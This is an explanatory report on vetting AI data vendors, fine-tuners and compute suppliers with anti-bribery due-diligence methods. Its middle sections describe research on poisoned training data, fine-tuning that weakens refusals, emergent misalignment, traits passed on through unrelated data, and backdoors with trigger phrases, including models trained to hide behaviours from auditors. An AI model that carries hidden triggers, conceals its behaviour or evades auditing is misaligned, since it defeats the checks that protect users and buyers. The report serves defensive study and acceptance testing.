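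Hu and colleagues' affected models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests of ability. This is the most awkward finding for a buyer, because an app developer could train on a vendor's new dataset, see its usual test scores hold steady, and conclude that nothing was wrong.

These studies also undermine the case for judging a data vendor's risk by the size of its contract. An FCPA compliance team reasonably spends more time on a $50 million deal than on a small one, since a bigger deal can hide a bigger bribe. But a data vendor with a small contract could deliver 250 bad documents as easily as one with a large contract, so a buyer that skips its small vendors to save money may be skipping vendors that are just as risky.

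### Provenance records

A provenance record describes where data came from and what has happened to it since. For a batch of hospital records, it might list the hospital, the date of collection, the permission the hospital gave, the firm that removed patients' names, the people who added labels, and every later correction. The buyer needs a record for each batch, because a vendor's statement that it "works with leading hospitals" doesn't show where a particular file came from.

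The buyer should get the records with the initial delivery and new ones with every later version. Comparing them can show that a vendor has added a source or replaced its labelers, even if nobody mentioned it. If a hospital discovers that it had no right to share its 2024 data, the buyer can also use the records to find the affected files instead of throwing out the whole dataset. Removing the influence of those files from a model already trained on them is much harder.

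But the vendor normally writes the records, so they have the same weakness as a sales agent's annual certification. A dishonest vendor can invent a source, and an honest one may repeat what a subcontractor told it. The buyer can test the records by picking a few batches at random and contacting the original sources. A hospital named as a source might say it has never heard of the vendor, which the buyer would not have learned from another questionnaire.

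### File hashes

A hash is a checksum, like those that LiteLLM published after its attack. With a secure method, it is impractical to create a different file with the same hash. During the initial check, the buyer calculates a hash for every file it has reviewed and keeps the list on its own systems. Before each training run, it calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list. If the only list is on the vendor's server, an intruder who changes the data could change the list to match.

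Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes as the defense against changes in the content at web addresses, and the maintainers of six datasets adopted them. But when the researchers tried the check on a dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018, about 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have discarded about 62% of the available images, probably in most cases because somebody had resized or compressed them. A buyer that receives the files from its vendor mostly avoids this problem, because nobody has a reason to resize them afterwards.

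A hash is also useless if nobody checks the data against it. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could check them. Prosecutors ask companies whether they have ever used their audit rights, and a cautious buyer could likewise ask whether it has ever checked its hashes.

The more basic limitation is that a hash can't show whether a file was sound to begin with, only whether it has changed since the buyer calculated the hash. If 250 bad documents were in the first delivery, their hashes will match at every later check. Carlini and colleagues state that their proposed defense assumes the original list was sound and its maintainer honest. To find faults that were there from the start, the buyer has to look at the data.

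A buyer could avoid some new faults by waiting a few days before training on a new dataset version. Wikipedia, for example, regularly releases copies of all its articles, and each copy preserves any vandalism present when it was made, even if an editor removes it from the page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors catch about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding each copy back for a day would keep out most of the vandalism. A one-day delay would also have been long enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM files.

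### How many documents to read

Nobody can read 10 million documents, so a buyer would read a random sample. Suppose that 250 of the 10 million are bad. Each document in the sample then has a chance of 250 in 10 million, or 0.0025%, of being one of them. If *p* is the share of bad documents and *n* is the number the buyer reads, the chance of finding at least one is very nearly

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

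A buyer that samples 10,000 documents has about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the 250 bad ones. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer would have to read about 120,000.

The same formula shows why sampling works well for ordinary carelessness. The last column below assumes that a reviewer needs one minute per document.

| Share of documents that are bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Reading time |
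|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | About 5 hours |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 50 hours |
| 0.0025% (250 in 10 million) | About 120,000 | About 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person |

If a vendor mislabels a tenth of its hospital records, an afternoon of reading should be more than enough to reveal it. Rare faults are much harder to rule out by sampling. A buyer that reads 10,000 of 10 million documents and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3,000 of the 10 million are bad, and 3,000 is twelve times the number Souly and colleagues needed.

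These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every bad document they see. If they notice only half, the chance of finding one in a sample of 10,000 falls to about 12%, and the sample needed for a 95% chance doubles to about 240,000. Reviewers may notice even fewer if the documents were designed to look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of a language model that judges the quality of each example and three programs that search for unusual text. In most setups, these tools detected none of the planted examples, which read like ordinary material on the right topic.

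Automatic filters can also miss errors that nobody took much care to hide. Zhang and colleagues examined code from one of the anti-AI tools and found made-up facts, broken logic or similar defects in 66.5% of the samples. Yet 93.6% passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. If a buyer ran a filter with those pass rates on all 10 million documents, it would remove about 16 of the 250 bad ones and roughly 500,000 good ones. The filter mostly checked the code's form and was never meant to check whether the code was correct.

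A buyer can considerably improve its odds of finding bad documents by using hashes to decide what to read. Suppose it reviewed the first version of the dataset thoroughly, and hashes show that only 50,000 of the 10 million documents in the second version are new or different. If all 250 bad documents are among those 50,000, a random sample of about 600 has a 95% chance of including one, so the buyer needs ten hours of reading instead of a year. The method fails if the bad documents were in the first version, because reviewers would skip them as unchanged. The initial check should therefore use a much larger sample than later ones.

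If a delivery contains 250 bad documents, finding one still leaves 249. A buyer that finds a bad document should hold back the whole delivery, find out where the document came from, and read everything else from the same source. It can trace the source only if it has provenance records.

### Auditing the vendor's subcontractors

The source of a problem may be a firm the buyer has no contract with. A data vendor can pay other companies to collect, label or write its data, and those companies may hire freelancers. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied this less than tampering with the public web.

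FCPA practice suggests how to check these firms, though applying it to data vendors is an inference. The buyer would first require a list of every firm that handles its data, and notice before the vendor adds another. In the Company A story, the distributor's new local partner needed its own full check, however good the distributor's reputation was, and a new labeling firm would need one too. The contract would also have to require the vendor to obtain audit rights from its subcontractors on the buyer's behalf, since the buyer cannot demand them from firms it has never dealt with.

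The next step is to choose which subcontractors to audit. Some should be chosen at random, so that none can be sure of avoiding an audit, and others because they have red flags. A common warning sign in bribery cases is too much pay for the work, but in data labeling it may be too little. If a subcontractor charges $3 for each medical summary that a doctor has supposedly checked, and a proper check takes ten minutes, the doctor would earn at most $18 an hour. That is hard to believe in most wealthy countries, so either the checks take much less time or somebody else is doing them.

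An auditor could compare the labelers' pay records with the hours their accounts were active, confirm a few of their qualifications, and talk to some of them without a manager present. These checks would cover labor practices as well as quality. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the buyer itself should choose and pay the auditor, and the factory studies suggest sending a different auditor next time.

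The audit results can guide the sampling too. If a new subcontractor supplied 100,000 of the 10 million documents, including all 250 bad ones, reading about 1,200 of its documents gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. But if the buyer doesn't know which of 100 equally large subcontractors supplied the bad documents, it would need to read 1,200 from each, which brings the total back to 120,000.

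Even a complete list of subcontractors would not have included LiteLLM, because it is software that Mercor used, not a company that Mercor hired to handle data. To learn about such weaknesses, a buyer has to ask separately which software tools the vendor depends on and how quickly it updates them. The vendor may refuse to answer a small customer, just as it may refuse an audit. But a small customer that has received the files can still hash them and read a sample without anyone's permission.

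## What can go wrong with a fine-tuner after the initial check?

A buyer of fine-tuning has to judge the model it receives by how the model behaves, because nobody can read a model's file of numbers the way staff can read the documents in purchased training data.

Fine-tuning examples are often questions paired with good answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its answers resemble those in the examples. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50 (*Supervised fine-tuning*). But the makers of the legal assistant CoCounsel used about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers had refined over six months (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*).

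An initial check of a fine-tuner can cover its owners, staff, security and earlier work, but not the model the buyer will receive, because that model doesn't exist yet. Every later job also produces a new model, even if the fine-tuner only adds a few hundred examples or switches to a newer base model (the model training starts from). Sometimes it has to switch. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so anyone still using one had to replace it.

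*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety document for open models. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to update or replace the document with new test results, because safety properties "do not automatically transfer".

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on two models widely used at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, gave them to each model before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst score.

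Fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. An honest fine-tuner wouldn't do that, but it might well use something like Alpaca, a popular public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rates differ because the two experiments gave it different standing instructions.)

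Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data for purposes such as math, coding and medicine. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and purpose, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests on average across seven benchmarks. Math training lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Coding data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another, so a fine-tuner with a good record on one base model can't assume that the same data will be safe on the next.

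Tests of a model's main task can miss damage from fine-tuning. In a case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusals of generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But when testers pushed it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from an already poor 8.3% to zero. The share of its answers that gave reasons such as sex or religion rose from 67% to about 96%.

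The damage can also appear in only one language. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They gave it harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers as unsafe, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning, but they detected no change in English. Leaving out the Korean examples made no detectable difference to the increase. Three native Korean speakers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, also found an increase in unsafe answers, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's.

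Different tests can also give very different results for the same model. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic judges are unreliable when a fine-tuned model gives incoherent answers.

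Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, and a buyer can't predict which from the purpose of the job. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts, and seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from, and the medical models scored about 20% and 24% lower on safety.

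### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also give a model harmful behavior that was not in the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. GPT-4o trained on secure code did not show it.

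In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result with GPT-4o and tried the experiment on 12 open models. In one test, a model had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

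Yet only two of the 12 open models, both very large, became misaligned in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original study's best-known figure, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The misbehavior appeared late in training. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task without detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. A buyer should ask its fine-tuner to save copies of the model during training, in case the final one fails.

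Fine-tuning can go wrong even when the training data contains nothing malicious. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with the 4.0% another team had reported after training on deliberately bad code. But nearly a quarter of the answers from the model trained on aesthetic preferences were incoherent, which suggests that the training may simply have damaged it.

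A single overall score may not show which faults a model has. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and made-up facts, after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different faults. The developer of the app that summarizes doctors' visits would care most about made-up facts, so it should check that score separately.

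### Traits in unrelated data

Fine-tuners often save money by having one model write the training examples for another. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that this can pass on the first model's traits, even when the examples have nothing to do with those traits. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría describe and repeat the method in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a properly formatted list, then train a "student" built from the same base model on the rest. The student may then start naming owls as its favorite animal.

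In the most striking result, the teacher preferred Donald Trump. After training on the teacher's unrelated sequences, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's sequences. Reading the data would be unlikely to reveal such a problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to distinguish number lists written by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, and the program did barely better than chance.

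Cloud and colleagues also reported that misalignment could pass from teacher to student, which would matter far more to a buyer than a preference for a particular animal. It is unclear how often any of this happens in commercial work. One of the three models in the reproduction, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect disappears if the developer retrains the whole model instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on, but LoRA is so popular that this finding is less reassuring to buyers.

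A teacher model can pass traits to a student through ordinary text as well as lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five traits passed strongly through text that the teacher had only paraphrased. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trait can also pass through the scores a model gives to a student's answers. A buyer should therefore know about every model that wrote, rewrote or graded the training examples.

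### When nobody meant any harm

Anti-bribery checks are designed to find people with something to hide, so they can miss a fine-tuner that accidentally weakens a model's refusals. It could pass every background check and truthfully certify that its data contained nothing harmful. Asking it more questions wouldn't help, because it doesn't know that its loan assistant now goes along with discrimination. Regulation may not prompt a check either, since fine-tuning jobs this small would almost certainly fall below the EU's computing threshold for modified models.

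An honest fine-tuner has good reason to cooperate with testing, since it also wants a working model. The buyer can show the fine-tuner some of the failures and ask for a repair, but should keep some test prompts secret. Otherwise, the fine-tuner may end up fixing little beyond the failures it was shown.

The buyer's state of mind can change too. If the buyer sees the loan assistant fail the fair-lending test and uses it anyway, the buyer can no longer call the result an accident. This is close to willful blindness, though whether it has legal consequences depends on the law that applies.

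### An acceptance test for a fine-tuned model

These experiments suggest how a buyer could test each delivery. The procedure below is an inference from them, not an established standard.

1. Before the job starts, the buyer and the fine-tuner agree on which behaviors matter and how large a decline would be unacceptable. If they wait until the model arrives, they may be tempted to accept whatever it does.
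2. The buyer tests the base model. Without this baseline, it couldn't tell new faults from old ones, such as the loan model's poor fair-lending record before fine-tuning.
3. The buyer gives the fine-tuned model the same prompts under the same settings. The prompts should cover the main task, generally harmful requests, dangers specific to the product, and every language its customers use. They should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score.
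4. The buyer repeats the test, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Training varies as well. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' three runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the judge flagged 19.2%, 15.5% and 18.9% of the Korean answers. For a high-risk product, the buyer could pay for a second training run.
5. People who don't know which model wrote which answer read a sample, to check the automatic judge.
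6. The fine-tuner hands over a record of the base model and its version, hashes of the data files, the models that helped produce the data, the training settings and the random seed. A record like this from Cursor would have told customers about Kimi K2.5.
7. The fine-tuner signs the model's weights (its file of parameters), and the buyer checks the signature before testing the model and again before using it.

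To sign the weights, the fine-tuner hashes the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the signature came from the holder of the secret key and that the file hasn't changed since. A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't mean that the model is good.

A buyer often can't do the last step, because the provider of a closed model usually keeps the fine-tuned version on its own servers. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that none let outsiders verify that customers are using the version tested in a published safety evaluation. The buyer can still record the version name and regularly rerun a small, fixed set of prompts, but this check could miss a subtle change.

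If the model fails, the fine-tuner may be able to repair it. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of the base model's own refusals and added five copies of each to the training data. This reduced the increase in flagged Korean answers, but the model also refused more harmless requests. The repair produces a new model, which needs the whole test again.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the base model for the doctors' app refuses 98% of harmful requests, such as one for another patient's records. The developer wants to know if fine-tuning has lowered this to 95%. If it has, the share of harmful requests that get through would be two and a half times as high, up from 2% to 5%.

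The developer has to choose how often it can tolerate being wrong. A common choice is a 5% significance level, which means that the test would wrongly report a difference between two equally safe models 5% of the time. Another is 80% power, which means that it would detect a real drop of this size 80% of the time. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, the number of prompts for each model is approximately

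*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With refusal rates of 0.98 and 0.95, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 ÷ 0.0009, or about 585. On average, the base model would fail to refuse about 12 of the 585 requests, and the worse model about 29. With only 100 prompts, the developer would expect two failures from the base model and five from the worse one, a difference that could easily be chance.

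The number depends heavily on how small a drop the developer wants to detect.

| Correct refusals fall from 98% to | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 135 |
| 95% | About 585 |
| 97% | About 3,820 |

The formula assumes that each model gets its own set of prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, the developer can use McNemar's test, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did. This test counts only the prompts where one model fails and the other doesn't. At best, about 260 prompts would be enough, if the new model fails on every prompt the old one did and some others. The developer can't know in advance whether this will happen, so planning for 585 is safer.

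The developer needs 585 prompts for every group it wants to judge separately. Three languages would take 1,755, and an English-only test could have missed the problem that Nikkumbh and colleagues found in Korean. Running the same 585 prompts three times isn't a substitute, because it doesn't cover any new requests. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If the developer ran 20 separate tests on a model that hadn't changed, it should expect about one to show a difference by chance, so it should repeat a borderline failure with fresh prompts before rejecting the model.

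Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the model is as safe as before, since this test misses one in five drops of the size it was built to detect. A stricter rule would accept the model only if the results rule out a drop of more than three points. If both models refuse 98% of the 585 requests, the developer can be 95% confident that any drop is smaller than about 1.6 points.

### Hidden behavior in a model that passes

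All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will ask. A dishonest fine-tuner, or an intruder, could train a model to misbehave only after a particular phrase, as in the experiments with planted documents. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with three "magic words" added to each request, and on 100 examples of refusing harmful requests without those words. The harmfulness rate was 63.3% when the test prompts included the three words. On the ordinary test, without them, it was 4.2%, compared with 1.8% for the original model. A 585-prompt test would miss a change that small about a third of the time.

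A buyer could hire auditors to look for hidden behavior, but auditors often fail to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and could submit ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But it also knew there was something to find, which a real buyer wouldn't.

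*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that retrains part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behavior even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other methods. The auditor would also need access to the model's weights.

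FCPA-style checks of the fine-tuner are most useful against deliberate sabotage, which the acceptance test is worse at detecting than accidental damage. A saboteur needs a motive and access to the training data or weights. Background checks, questions about who can access the files, and audits of the training records make sabotage harder to carry out or easier to trace. They do little about accidental damage.

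### Providers that vet their customers

Companies that let customers fine-tune models on their platforms face a similar risk in reverse, because the customer may be trying to produce a harmful model. OpenAI and Microsoft check each new model as well as the customer's identity. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories, such as threats and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure platform, then tests the finished model before the customer can use it.

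Screening only the training data would be a weak safeguard. In 2023, OpenAI's data filter flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 plainly harmful examples. Even a perfect filter would let the Alpaca dataset through, because it contains nothing harmful.

Buyers can't substitute these checks for their own. OpenAI's 13 categories don't include fair lending or made-up medical facts, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations. The checks can also be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a dataset that had passed the safety check now failed it with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

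OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Some fine-tuners will probably move to open models on servers they control, where no provider has to approve the result. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), organizations may already be reusing fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training. The buyer's acceptance test may then be the only safety test not run by the fine-tuner.

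## What can go wrong at a compute supplier after the initial check?

A buyer can test a fine-tuned model before using it, but a buyer of computing power usually receives only login details. It then runs its code and processes its data on machines in a building its staff may never enter.

Suppose the developer of the doctors' app rents servers from a young cloud company. The cloud company owns the chips but leases space in another firm's data center, where that firm's guards and technicians work. The developer trusts both firms with patients' records and its model's weights, but it has a contract only with the cloud company.

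Foreign adversaries also target US data centers, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), because these facilities concentrate sensitive data, house export-controlled chips, and depend on control systems that an intruder could manipulate. The law firm recommends precautions at every stage of a data center project, so it evidently doesn't consider one early check enough.

### What the buyer depends on

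| What matters to the buyer | How it can change during the contract | What might reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and runs the data center | An investor buys a stake, a lender takes over, or the owner hires another firm to run the site | Ownership registers, company filings, or a contract term that requires notice |
| Where the servers are | The supplier moves the work to another site, perhaps abroad | Site visits and network response times |
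| Who else has access | A new maintenance contractor gets keys or passwords | Access logs, if the buyer has a right to see them |
| Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine | A technician replaces a chip or installs new firmware (the built-in software that controls it) | Remote attestation |
| Whether the supplier subleases capacity | The supplier runs short of servers and rents some from another firm | An audit of the supplier's contracts and invoices |

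Facts confirmed in the initial check can change during a contract, some much faster than others. A sale of the data center usually takes months and produces paperwork. But the supplier may be able to move a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) within minutes and without telling the customer.

Subleasing can change everything else in the table at once. If the cloud company rents extra servers from a firm in another country, the app may run on different hardware, under different owners and staff. The developer's original file on the cloud company would still be accurate, much as Company A's file on its distributor was, but it wouldn't cover the second firm. A contract that requires the developer's consent before any sublease would be more useful than a longer questionnaire, if the developer could detect a breach.

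### How a chip proves what it is

The developer can check some of the hardware without visiting. In remote attestation, a chip gives a distant customer cryptographic proof of its identity and configuration. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the version in AMD's server processors, explains that without attestation, a customer could not tell if a dishonest host ran the customer's program unencrypted while claiming otherwise, altered the code before loading it, or ran a different program that imitated the real one.

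Attestation usually comes with a confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts the memory so that the cloud company's own software can't read it. AI developers also need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. For GPUs made by NVIDIA, the leading supplier, the procedure in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. Each GPU contains a secret that the manufacturer has fused into it. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key. Altered firmware would produce a different key.
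2. The customer's software asks the GPU for a report. The request should include a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The GPU signs a report that identifies its firmware and driver.
4. The software follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, to confirm that the key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU.
5. The software checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. If they don't match, the customer should not send its data.

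Intel considers it safer to check the processor as well as the GPU, because the GPU relies on the processor to manage the data that passes between them.

According to NVIDIA, a successful check establishes that the GPU is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware. Few FCPA checks produce evidence this firm, and this one is easy to repeat. The developer's software could request a new report every time it starts a server, whereas few companies audit their third parties even once a year. NVIDIA also offers Fleet Intelligence, a service that continuously monitors a data center's chips and includes attestation. A tenant would probably need its supplier to install the service and share the results.

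### What attestation leaves out

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation reports from Intel's and AMD's processors certify that a chip is genuine and what software it is running, but don't show where the machine is. An operator could therefore promise to run the work in a guarded data center but run it on a machine in its own office.

The makers of processors with encrypted memory don't claim to protect them from everyone who can open the case. The encryption protects against some physical attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading its data, but not against an attacker who connects a device between the processor and its memory. Researchers have done this for under $1,000. Some recent attacks also extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, which could let an attacker sign a false report that looks genuine.

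Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second proof from a separate security chip, which the cloud provider has certified as part of its own platform. Their method ties both proofs to the same physical machine, and they built a working version on Google Cloud with Intel processors. But the customer then has to trust the provider. The researchers assume that a provider wouldn't attack its own machines because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That is reasonable for a company like Google, but less so for a small cloud company that is close to bankruptcy or has a new owner with other priorities, and an acquisition wouldn't necessarily change any of the certificates.

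Response times give some independent evidence of location. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers of the sender of the request, as long as the reply really came from that chip. A slow reply proves very little, since it could come from a nearby chip on a congested network.

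*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing in this limited way, to reject claimed locations that don't fit the evidence. It also tries to recognize individual GPUs from small differences in how quickly they reach their memory. TechInformed described an NVIDIA tool that estimates a GPU's location from how long it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. Data center operators install the tool themselves, so an operator with something to hide could choose not to install it.

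Attestation also doesn't show who owns the supplier, who has a key to the server room, or whether the supplier has subleased the work, since another firm's GPU would be just as genuine. Some reports cover only the software present at launch, so they would not show a later change. Confirming that the chip and firmware are genuine also doesn't show whether the model running on them was fine-tuned well.

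### The SL5 Standard for AI Security

Large AI developers need more protection than a report over the network can give them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it might take to protect the most powerful models from the best-equipped governments. It addresses an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security specialists from leading AI labs, published the standard as a preliminary draft in spring 2026. It adds guidance for AI to NIST SP 800-53, an established US catalog of security controls.

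Before accepting AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), a company that follows the draft would test a sample of them. The tests should confirm that the host computer can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects firmware without a proper signature. A buyer might run a similar acceptance test on a fine-tuned model.

Testing a sample of chips is much better at finding a design fault than at finding sabotage of a few chips. If every chip in a delivery of 10,000 has the same fault, testing one could be enough to reveal it. But if somebody has tampered with only ten of the 10,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including any of them. The company can run attestation on every chip, which helps if the tampering changed the firmware but may not if it changed the circuits.

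The draft has a separate control for reviewing suppliers. It covers foreign ownership, control or influence, and whether a supplier can properly assess its own suppliers. The company decides how often to do the review, because the NIST text leaves the interval blank and the task force has not filled it in. But the task force also asks for "rigorous, continuous assessment of all suppliers". A review every three years could satisfy the control's wording, though it would be hard to describe as continuous.

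The task force recommends rescreening employees in the least sensitive jobs every 18 months and those in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months, as well as after certain role changes or warning signs. It leaves the interval for suppliers open, as does FCPA guidance. The draft doesn't explain why it treats employees and suppliers differently, but one possibility is that suppliers vary too much for a single interval to suit them all.

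Physical inspections can take place at random, on a schedule, or when something suggests a need. Examples of such signs in the NIST text include a change in the packaging, the factory's location, or the company selling the part. The task force recommends inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

These measures are meant for companies that own their hardware or can dictate how someone else runs it. A small developer that rents chips by the hour can't X-ray them, but it could ask its cloud company whether anyone tested a sample, and ask to see the results. Even the largest labs can't get everything they want from current chips. Thiergart and colleagues report that the security designs of commercial accelerators don't cover physical attacks, and that some missing features would take chipmakers years to develop.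 Nobody has yet shown how well the draft would work in practice.

### When the supplier checks the customer

Compute suppliers also have to vet their customers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a company that sells servers to a buyer in another country needs to know who will really use them.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers meant for customers in China. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth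 allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, whose chief executive argued that the men had deceived the company too.

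As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The two insiders allegedly tried to get the holds lifted and weaken the audits, partly by arranging for a "friendly" auditor. If so, the case combines two problems familiar from anti-bribery work and factory inspections: senior people who want the sale to go through, and an auditor chosen by someone with an interest in the result.

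Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived company auditors and tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. In a re-check, an inspector should therefore ask for evidence the third party can't stage, as it could with boxes, labels and documents it supplies itself. The inspector could pick some servers at random, have them switched on, and request attestation reports over a direct cable. A replica couldn't produce a report, and the direct cable would prevent a real server elsewhere from answering in its place. The inspector could then compare the chips' identities with the manufacturer's records.

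Records from outside the buyer would also help. Running thousands of AI servers takes a lot of electricity, so a utility company's bills could show whether a buyer was running as many as it claimed. The investigators in the Shanghai property case also needed a source that the people hiding the owner did not control.

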